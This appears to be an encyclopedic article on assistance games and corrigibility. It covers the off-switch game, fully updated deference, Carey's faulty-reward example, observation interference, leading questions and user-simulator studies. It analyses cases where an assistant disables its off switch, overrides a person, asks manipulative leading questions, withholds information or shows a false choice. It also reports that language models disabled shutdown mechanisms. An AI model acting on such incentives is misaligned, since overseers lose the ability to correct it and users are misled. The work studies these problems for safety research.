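$$\sum_g b(g)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;g)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar R(s,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,R(s,a;g)$$

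An assistant with this fixed belief acts as if it were certain that its reward was $\bar R$. If the folder assistant expected to hear nothing more from the person, it would act as if archiving were certain to be worth 6.3 and deletion −5. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this equivalence well known and points out that it fails when the assistant can still learn about its reward. A person reaching for the off switch gives the assistant a chance to learn.

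### Hedging and keeping options open

Hedging means choosing an action that is fairly good for several goals over one that is best for a single goal. An assistant with a fixed belief may hedge too, because a compromise can have the highest average reward, as the archive does. Hedging helps only if a good compromise exists. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that knows people want either paperclips or staples but doesn't know which. Suppose the two are equally likely. If value is proportional to quantity, filling half the available space with each product earns half the maximum, which is the same as the average for making only paperclips. But if value grows with the square root of a product's share of the space, half of each earns 71 per cent of the maximum under either goal, while paperclips alone still average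 50 per cent.

A good hedge also gives the AI less reason to hand the decision to someone else. Arbital uses the example to argue that the mixture would probably score better, on average over the AI's beliefs about the goal, than whatever people would do if they took over.

Keeping options open does depend on learning. Suppose the folder assistant can move the folder to a holding area, where all four actions remain possible, and that the delay costs 1 point. With probability $q$, the person makes the goal clear before the assistant has to choose. Holding the folder is then worth

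$$10q + 6.3(1-q) - 1 = 5.3 + 3.7q$$

This is better than archiving at once if $q$ is above 0.27. If $q$ is zero, the assistant loses reward by keeping options open that it will never use. The same reasoning can prevent an irreversible mistake. Deletion was the best choice earlier, when the assistant was 90 per cent sure that the goal was to free space. With the same belief, it will hold the folder instead if it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of learning the goal first.

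### The off-switch game

Deference means letting the person decide when the assistant could have acted alone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot has one action in mind, which is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the person will either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth

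$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The inequality holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never smaller than $U$ or 0. Waiting is strictly better than both alternatives whenever the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative. For example, let $U$ be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $6 - 4 = 2$. Waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

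The robot gains from waiting only because the person's choice depends on $U$. If that choice were random and let the action through with probability $q$ whatever $U$ was, waiting would be worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. This is never more than the better of acting immediately, worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and stopping, worth $0$.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth

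$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

The robot stops deferring when this falls below 2, at $e = 0.4$. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

| Belief that $U = +10$ | Acting | Waiting for a faultless person | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. When the possible loss is larger, the robot tolerates more human error. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 99 per cent sure of a good outcome defers as long as the person errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. The robot also will not wait if interrupting the person would lower the payoff by more than waiting could raise it, which is at most 0.1 in the bottom row of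 the table.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also examined a robot that cannot always trust the person to be rational. It treated an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option, much like the fixed error rate above. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considered this unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had instead used a noisily rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

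$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, and $\pi_H'$ is the rate at which that probability rises with $U$. An override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices depend closely on what is good for them. The second is the robot's expected loss if overrides happened at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's decisions are weak evidence of whether it is driving well.

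Making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants can make it more willing to defer, but too much added uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced less value beyond a certain point because it could no longer identify which action was worth proposing. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. For robots that learn what a person wants from their stated preferences, Benavoli and colleagues proved that if the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty explicitly. A neural network that gives a single best estimate does not meet this condition.

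### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch, a limitation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot with a 0.6 belief can disable the switch, watch the person until it is sure of $U$, and then act only if $U$ is positive. If watching lowers the reward by $k$ points, this plan is worth $6 - k$, while deferring is worth $6 - 10e$. The robot therefore has an incentive to disable the switch if $k$ is less than $10e$, or less than 1 point for a person who errs one time in ten.

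Commentators usually credit the general form of this objection, which Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An uncertain AI may accept shutdown because people know something about its goal that it does not. But the AI can do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

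A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that no observation can reveal the true goal. Arbital argues that this also removes the AI's reason to defer. If people's behaviour depends on the true goal, the AI can learn the goal by watching them, and if it doesn't, the AI learns nothing about the goal from their decision to press the switch. The AI averages over any uncertainty it can never resolve, as in the equation for $\bar R$.

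The objection matters most if the AI ends up with a wrong belief about what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. If the AI is unsure only about the colour, it will never learn from evidence about colours that people do not want the paperclips.

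Defenders of the uncertainty approach accept the mathematics but deny that the behaviour is a fault. An assistant that is rightly confident and still obeys a mistaken order serves the person badly, so the person should want it to defer less as it learns more. If the person errs 5 per cent of the time and the assistant's belief of 0.99 is correct, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so always deferring leaves the person 0.4 worse off.

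This reply depends on the word "rightly". Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.99 when its evidence supports only 0.6. Acting is then actually worth 2 and deferring 5.5, so the person loses 3.5 if the assistant acts. Someone who sees more than about a 10 per cent chance of such overconfidence would be better off with an assistant that always defers. The two sides differ mainly on how far designers can trust the assistant's prior and its user model. The sceptics want an off switch for cases where these are wrong, which is when the assistant's own calculation gives the least protection.

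Correction can fail even when the assistant is not close to certain about the goal. In the block-building game described earlier, the robot that models the person as working alone completes the wrong shape if it starts out more than two thirds sure that this shape is the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* adds that the person cannot prevent this by moving differently, because if they put their block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side and completes the same wrong shape.

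### Faulty rewards and private information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that one sign error can remove the incentive to obey in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In Carey's example, a hidden parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programming error gives the robot a reward of $2 + 52\theta$ for the risky action instead.

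The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are better than the safe action, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its choice, and an order to shut down has no effect. In half of these cases $\theta$ is 1 and the person loses 50. That happens in 5 per cent of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game. The person can never gain more than 2 in a game, so their expected result is negative whatever orders they give. The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot's belief about the reward is correct.

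Carey then tried several repairs:

- **Hard-coding the shutdown command** works if the robot cannot avoid it. The person orders the safe action, and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can bypass the point where the command would reach it, it does.
- **Paying the robot a large reward for shutting down** makes a correctly programmed robot shut down as well, so the person gains nothing.
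- **Paying the robot what it would have earned by continuing** makes the outcome depend on trivial details. The robot stays within reach of the button if avoiding it carries a small cost, but avoids the button if that brings a small benefit.

Carey concluded that safe shutdown should depend on something like one small verified module being correct, rather than an entire prior and reward function.

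Deference can also be suboptimal when nobody has made an error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an assistant who want the same thing but have different information. In one example, the assistant has code to delete some files for the person. The person knows whether their operating system is the old version or the new one, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

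| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees, so the overall average is 1. The best plan, worth 7/4, is to run legacy code immediately and wait only when the code is modern. The assistant sometimes loses a point by running legacy code on version 2.0, but it gains three points by running it on version 1.0, where the person would have refused.

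Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can reduce deference further. In a variant, the person's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these systems, and type B code is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, which is worth 1. If the person can see the full number, always waiting is worth 7/6, but running type A code at once and waiting only with type B is worth 4/3. A person with version 1.1 can then approve the code safely, because they can infer from the wait that it is type B.

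If the person knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell them everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always waits. Partial communication does not guarantee this. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one available message changes the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In all these examples, less deference gives the person a higher payoff, so nothing has gone wrong by the game's measure. Garber and colleagues were concerned that a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. If it doesn't, a small gain in measured payoff could be a poor reason to give up control.

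### Steering what the person says

An assistant that learns from a person can also influence what that person tells it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how its final action is rewarded. In an assistance game, the action is scored by the goal the person had from the start. Other designs score it by the assistant's later estimate of the goal, which the assistant may be able to manipulate.

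Suppose the person is equally likely to want to free up space or to hand the project over to a colleague. Deleting the folder is worth 10 if they want space and −20 if they want a handover. Packaging it is worth 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. The assistant can ask a neutral question that reveals the goal, or a leading question ("Shall I just get rid of it?") that everyone answers with yes.

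| Question | Scored by the true goal | Scored by a later belief that takes the answer literally |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 2 | 10 |

An assistant scored by the true goal learns nothing from the leading question, because it knows that everyone says yes. Its best option is to package the folder, which has an average value of 2. An assistant scored by its later belief asks the leading question, becomes certain that the person wants the space, and deletes the folder. It gives itself a score of 10, although the true average value of the deletion is −5.

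Armstrong (2015) named this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*. Armstrong considered agents that hold a probability distribution over values and update it as they get new information. If such an agent will be judged by the values it ends up with, it has a motive to end up with values that are easy to satisfy.

Correct Bayesian updating removes the motive. If $o$ is the person's answer, then for any question the assistant might ask,

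$$\sum_o P(o)\,b'(g \mid o) = b(g)$$

Averaged over the possible answers, a correctly updated belief about the person's goal equals the belief held before the question, so the assistant cannot expect any question to make a high-reward goal more likely. A rule that takes every answer literally violates this equality because it ignores how the question affects the answer. An assistant that underestimates its influence on the person makes the same mistake, even if its reward formally depends on the true goal.

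The standard assistance game fixes $g$ at the start, so the assistant earns no reward for persuading the person to want something else. If people's goals change during a conversation, the designer has to decide whether the reward depends on the old goal or the new one, because the equation above doesn't specify which.

### Controlling what the person sees

Scoring an assistant by the true goal also removes its reason to look better than it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If they can't tell whether it works, the experiment averages −0.5, so they don't run it. An optimal assistant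 turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures, because the person can then run the experiment only when it will succeed. This raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.5. The paper cites earlier work showing that RLHF, by contrast, can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

Emmons and colleagues showed that an assistant in an assistance game can still have an incentive to deceive. Even if it shares the person's goal perfectly, it may have a reason to interfere with what the person observes. They define interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent one.

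One reason an assistant might interfere with what a person sees is that it has no other way to convey something it knows. For example, a person may be looking at a list of ten software versions when only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant can only edit the list, it should hide the incompatible versions. This interference looks harmless, and a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. It is unnecessary if the assistant can tell the person which versions work, but Emmons and colleagues warned that such communication takes time and that the person may misunderstand it.

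The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. The assistant can make one of the present options look like a graphics machine and see which one the person picks. It learns a strong preference by sacrificing a weak one, but it shows the person a false choice to do so. If the person can state their preferences directly and the assistant can send messages, an optimal solution exists without interference.

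An assistant can also have an incentive to withhold information from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two possible settings. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual lists the exact value of each setting, and a short summary identifies only the better one. A noisily rational person with $\beta = 1$ who reads the summary compares an average of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, the person almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. The average falls to 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual. This result depends heavily on the user model, in which people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake.

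Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. The person saw half of each product's value, while the assistant saw the other half for some products and could hide any of the five. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for the person. When the person was more rational, hiding too many products destroyed useful information. An assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid.

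They call this behaviour interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. But users rarely know an assistant's policy in such detail, and someone who doesn't would reasonably regard the false choice of computers as a lie.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

In all of these models, the assistant defers only when it expects this to earn more reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. Nayebi lists requirements for corrigibility, or remaining open to correction: an AI should obey a shutdown command, not prevent or cause one, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job. Nayebi proved that no single reward function can guarantee all of this across a class of environments that have an off action, a way for the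 AI to tamper with its reward, and catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as positive.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate rewards, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future possibilities
5. doing the task

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights are far enough apart that the safety rewards outweigh the task reward. In the off-switch example, the task payoffs run from −10 to 10, so they can differ by at most 20. If waiting earns a bonus of more than 20 over acting, and the other rewards are equal, the assistant waits whatever it believes about $U$. This holds even when the person makes errors or has different information from the assistant, so the effects that Garber and colleagues found disappear. Nayebi proved that when the assistant has learned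 the rewards imperfectly, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors in the rewards and in planning.

This guarantee can lower the assistant's reward. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure of a good outcome still waits for a person who is wrong one time in five, and earns 7.9 on average instead of 9.8. Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit to the person are logically independent, so an assistant can satisfy the single-step requirements and still do harm on average. To guarantee that the person benefits, Nayebi has to assume that they always stop the assistant when stopping is the better choice given what they know, and that being switched off does no harm on average. The design therefore relies on the person to judge when to intervene, rather than on the assistant to judge when to defer.

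Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for ignoring a shutdown command. Ordinary utilities cannot express this, because a large enough gain in one thing can always outweigh a fixed loss in another. The proposal therefore uses lexicographic utilities, which rank options by the most important consideration and use the next one only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several large language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

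Benavoli and colleagues also proposed letting people answer "I can't compare these", so that the assistant can tell a missing preference from a mistake. Standard preference data forces people to choose between two options even when they neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. They may then choose one option today and the other tomorrow. The researchers proved that this makes a fully rational person look irrational to the assistant, which weakens its reason to defer. For instance, suppose someone never errs when they have a preference, but finds 40 per cent of the choices incomparable and picks at random. An assistant that assumes one option is always better would put their error rate at about 20 per cent. If it were 85 per cent sure of its own plan, it would defer only to people with error rates below 15 per cent, so it would overrule this person even though they had made no mistakes.

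## What happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

An error in the assistant's model of the person leads to errors in its belief about what the person wants, and then in its reward. When the person in the first folder example deleted one old draft, an assistant that assumed noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$ raised the probability of *tidy* to 0.46 and lowered that of *archive* to 0.23. An assistant that assumed the person tended to pick the worse option ($\beta = -1$) would draw the opposite conclusion from the same deletion, giving *archive* 0.56 and *tidy* 0.15. Few designers would assume $\beta = -1$, but the deletion alone doesn't rule it out.

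### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, showed how general this ambiguity is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, for what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases and turns $R$ into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$.

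Suppose someone always archives finished projects and never deletes one. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | What the person wants | What would serve them |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | To keep the files | Archiving |
| Picks the worst option | To be rid of the files | Deleting |
| Does the same thing whatever they want | Nothing in particular | Anything |

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person for longer won't show which one is right. Any reward function fits the person's behaviour, because an observer can always pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

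This ambiguity puts a floor under the assistant's worst-case regret. Let archiving be worth 10 and deleting −10 if the person wants to keep the files, and the reverse if they want to be rid of them. Whichever action the assistant picks, its regret is 20 under one of the two goals. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 10 under both, and nothing does better in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same holds in general: every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof compares a reward function with its negative. A policy $\pi$ worth $V^\pi_R$ under $R$ is worth $-V^\pi_R$ under $-R$, so its two regrets have a fixed sum:

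$$\big[V^*_R - V^\pi_R\big] + \big[V^*_{-R} + V^\pi_R\big] = V^*_R + V^*_{-R}$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy for each reward. At least one of the two regrets must be half the sum or more. The sum is also the largest regret any policy can have under $R$, and the policy that is best for $-R$ has that regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, favours the wrong explanations. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that does so. An explanation whose planner ignores the reward is barely longer than that minimum, because the reward can be zero everywhere. Another very short explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A realistic explanation is longer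 because it also has to specify where the person falls short of what they want. Simplicity also fails to separate a realistic explanation from one with both the reward and the planner reversed, because two minus signs barely lengthen the program.

The argument assumes that a person's pattern of mistakes is complicated even to someone who knows all of that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that a simple way to infer the mistakes from the behaviour would undermine the argument.

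People infer each other's goals every day, and the theorem shows that they must rely on assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and give the example of a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, blushes and looks at the floor. An observer who assumes that shame signals a failure to get what one wanted can conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Shame is useful here as evidence of what the contestant wanted, but it would be dangerous to build an assistant that simply minimised shame, because it would have the wrong goal. Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, and every assistant described so far depends on it or on something similar.

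Unlimited data would not remove the assistant's dependence on a model of human error. An assistant with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences could predict the person perfectly, but it would still have to work out what they want. Checking its predictions, the usual test of a model, would not help because perfect predictions include the person's mistakes. The assistant doesn't need to know which actions are mistakes if it only imitates people, but it does if it is to do better than them. A full account of human error may be as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. A crude error model is often good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but is less likely to be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

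### When the true goal is missing

A designer can also leave the person's goal off the assistant's list of possible goals. In the request to "deal with the old project folder", the possible goals were to free space (probability 0.5), tidy up (0.3) or hand the project over to a colleague (0.2). If the designer never thought of the handover, the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.625 for freeing space and 0.375 for tidying up. It still archives the folder, which happens to be worth 5 to someone who wants a handover.

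Evidence makes this worse. Suppose the person writes a short guide to the files. The user model gives this a probability of 0.02 for someone who is tidying and 0.001 for someone who is freeing space. Neither goal explains the guide well, but Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, so the probability of tidying rises to 0.92. A second action like it raises the probability to 0.996. Now more confident, the assistant sorts the files, which is worth nothing to this person, when packaging them would have been worth 10.

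The model gave the first action a total probability of only 0.008, and a run of such unlikely actions suggests that the list of goals is incomplete. A designer can use this by adding a goal called "something else", under which the person is equally likely to take any of, say, ten actions. If this goal's probability starts at 0.05, it rises to 0.39 after the first action and 0.78 after the second. The assistant still doesn't know what to do for the person, but it has a reason to stop and ask.

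### When the person is less rational than the model assumes

Overestimating $\beta$ makes an assistant read too much into each action. Suppose the person deletes one draft and the assistant has to decide whether to delete the others. Deleting them is worth 1 under *tidy*, 0 under *space* and $-k$ under *archive*, so it has a positive expected value if $k$ is below the ratio of the probability of *tidy* to that of *archive*, which is $0.75\,e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant deletes if a wrong deletion does up to about twice as much harm as a right one does good. With $\beta = 3$, it deletes even if the harm is up to about 15 times the good. If the true value is 1, an assistant that assumes 3 will take risks that the evidence doesn't justify. Underestimating $\beta$ makes the assistant learn slowly and hedge for longer than it needs to.

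If people's mistakes are random, more evidence corrects either error. In this example with $\beta = 1$, each draft the person deletes multiplies the odds of *tidy* against *archive* by $e$, and each one they leave divides them by $e$. Someone who wants a tidy folder and deletes more drafts than they leave will eventually convince the assistant that *tidy* is the goal, whatever positive $\beta$ it assumes.

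Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the person wants a tidy folder but procrastinates, so they delete 6 of 20 drafts and leave 14. The odds of *tidy* against *archive* fall by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. The assistant treats each delay as independent evidence, although procrastination causes them all. In the off-switch game, human error also gave the robot less reason to wait, but the robot knew the error rate. Here the assistant is confident because it does not know about the bias.

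### When the person is still learning what they want

Noisy rationality also assumes that people know what their options are worth to them. Someone trying out a new filing system doesn't know yet, and their early choices are partly experiments. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a bandit problem in which each option, or arm, gives a random reward. In each round the person suggests an arm, but a robot decides which one to pull. The person then sees the reward, while the robot sees only the suggestions, so it has to learn about the arms from someone who is still learning about them.

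If the person already knows the best arm and suggests it most often, the robot can follow the most frequent suggestion and will make only a finite number of mistakes on average. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. If a good arm gives poor rewards at first, a person who always suggests the arm with the best record will stop suggesting it. The robot assumes the person knows the arm is worse and never pulls it again, so neither of them finds out that it was good. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can go on losing reward at a constant average rate. A robot that expects the person to learn can avoid this by occasionally trying every arm, less and less often over time, and otherwise following the most frequent suggestion.

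They also trained robots for games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each robot was a neural network that learned to help one kind of simulated person. The table gives the change in reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| The best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
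| The same arm if it just paid out, otherwise a different one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that might still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-optimal calculation | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, help from a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help. The correct model helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who had little to gain and lost a little because the training was imperfect. In a separate test of inference alone, Chan and colleagues found that after five choices, a robot that ignored learning often had a worse estimate of the arms than it started with.

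Modeling the details of the learning correctly also mattered, though a wrong model was not always harmful. The robot trained with the learner in the top row helped all four weaker learners. The robot trained with the near-optimal learner made things worse for every learner except the one in the fourth row.

The person who switches arms after every failure plays poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because their next suggestion shows whether the last pull was rewarded. The robot can then play almost as well as if it had seen the reward itself. Chan and colleagues tested no real people, so their experiments don't show which of these learners, if any, resembles a real person.

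### How much does a small error matter?

Every user model will be wrong to some degree, so the approach is usable only if small errors do limited damage. Sceptics think a slightly wrong model of how people reveal their goals could lead to a slightly wrong reward, and a powerful system that maximised it might still cause a catastrophe. If the system also stopped deferring to people once its uncertainty was low, nobody could correct it.

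Defenders answer that some conclusions are hard to get wrong. For example, people give an enormous amount of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and a model that missed it would have to be more than slightly wrong. Sceptics respond that everyday actions reveal very little about how people rank distant futures. If an assistant assumed noisy rationality and learned only from such actions, small changes in its model could greatly change its conclusions about those futures. Defenders largely accept this, but point out that people can also say what they would hate. These statements help a great deal, but the assistant then needs a model of when to believe them.

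The procrastinator example shows how both sides can be right. An error in $\beta$ changes only how fast the assistant learns. But if the person deletes 55 drafts out of 100, the odds of *tidy* against *archive* rise by a factor of about 22,000, and if they delete 45, the odds fall by the same factor. A small change in how often the person procrastinates therefore reverses the conclusion, and more data moves the two results further apart. The damage depends less on the size of the error than on whether it reverses the conclusion in this way.

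An assistant's model of a person is wrong if, for example, it assumes a constant discount rate when the person discounts the future hyperbolically and so changes plans as a temptation gets close. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* examines mathematically whether the error in the inferred reward is roughly proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. If it is, a plausible model of bounded rationality may be enough to learn a good reward. If slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, researchers should probably give up on inferring rewards from behaviour.

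Answering this question requires a sensible measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing their values directly is misleading, because $R$ and $1000R$ are far apart but favour the same policies, while $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are almost equal but favour opposite ones. Another question in the agenda is how an assistant should act if it knows only that its reward lies within a certain distance of the true one. The worst-case planning described earlier is one possible answer.

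### Inferring biases and beliefs along with goals

One response is to put the biases into the model and infer them together with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss experiments by Evans and colleagues in which simulated people walk around a small town with vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some are noisily rational. Others would give in to a doughnut store if they passed it, against their long-term plans, and either fail to foresee this or take a different route to avoid it. An observer who knows about these types can work out from the route both what someone likes and how they plan.

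This worked reasonably well, partly because the list of types was short and included nobody who acts against their own interests. Even so, some of the conclusions did not settle whether a person was very erratic or failed to foresee temptation. A richer user model avoids some false conclusions but leaves more explanations open, so the assistant needs more evidence or stronger assumptions to choose between them.

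The simulated people could also be mistaken about which restaurants were open, and someone who walked to a closed noodle shop still wanted noodles. Similarly, suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to want space or an archive, and then sees them delete the folder. If 80 per cent of people who want space do this, and only 5 per cent of people who want an archive, the probability of *archive* falls to 0.06. But if three in ten people wrongly believe there is a backup, and 60 per cent of those who believe this and want an archive delete the folder, the probability falls only to 0.21. An assistant that allows for this mistake can also help by telling the person that there is no backup.

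Modelling a person as irrational can make the assistant more controlling. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that if a person pursues their goals imperfectly, an assistant that maximises those goals gains by taking control of the person's choices. Their framework has no term for self-determination, so it doesn't penalise the assistant for taking control.

### Simulated users

Developers of language-model assistants face the same problem when they train an assistant in conversation with a simulated user, because the simulator is then the user model. The simulator is usually a second language model told to play a person.

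In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to real people. They trained copies of one small assistant and varied only the simulator. One simulator was a language model role-playing a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Language-model judges scored each conversation. They could see the simulated user's goal but the assistant couldn't, so this was a form of training on hidden goals.

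Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time and to the role-play-trained one 57.3 per cent of the time.

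The role-play-trained assistant improved, but mainly at talking to the simulator it was trained with. Suh and colleagues found that it scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. A developer who tested the role-play-trained assistant only with its own simulator would have seen a large gain, even though real users saw none.

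Simulated users also distort evaluations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, who all used the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too polite, gave too much information at once and rarely got annoyed. Very short messages made up 29 per cent of the human turns and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's.

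*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States and found that the simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. Developers therefore cannot correct for this error by subtracting a fixed amount from agents' scores.

Simulators predict averages better than they predict individuals. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four assistants, and GPT-4o simulated each person based on their profile. The simulated people reproduced the overall ranking of the assistants, but they matched individual judgements far less well than people matched their own. They also chose different topics and were much more like one another than the real participants were. Such simulators may be good enough for choosing which assistant to release, but their errors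 about individuals are a serious weakness when training an assistant to work out what a particular person wants.

### When simulated users object

An assistant also learns from whether the person objects. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated user replies in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each.

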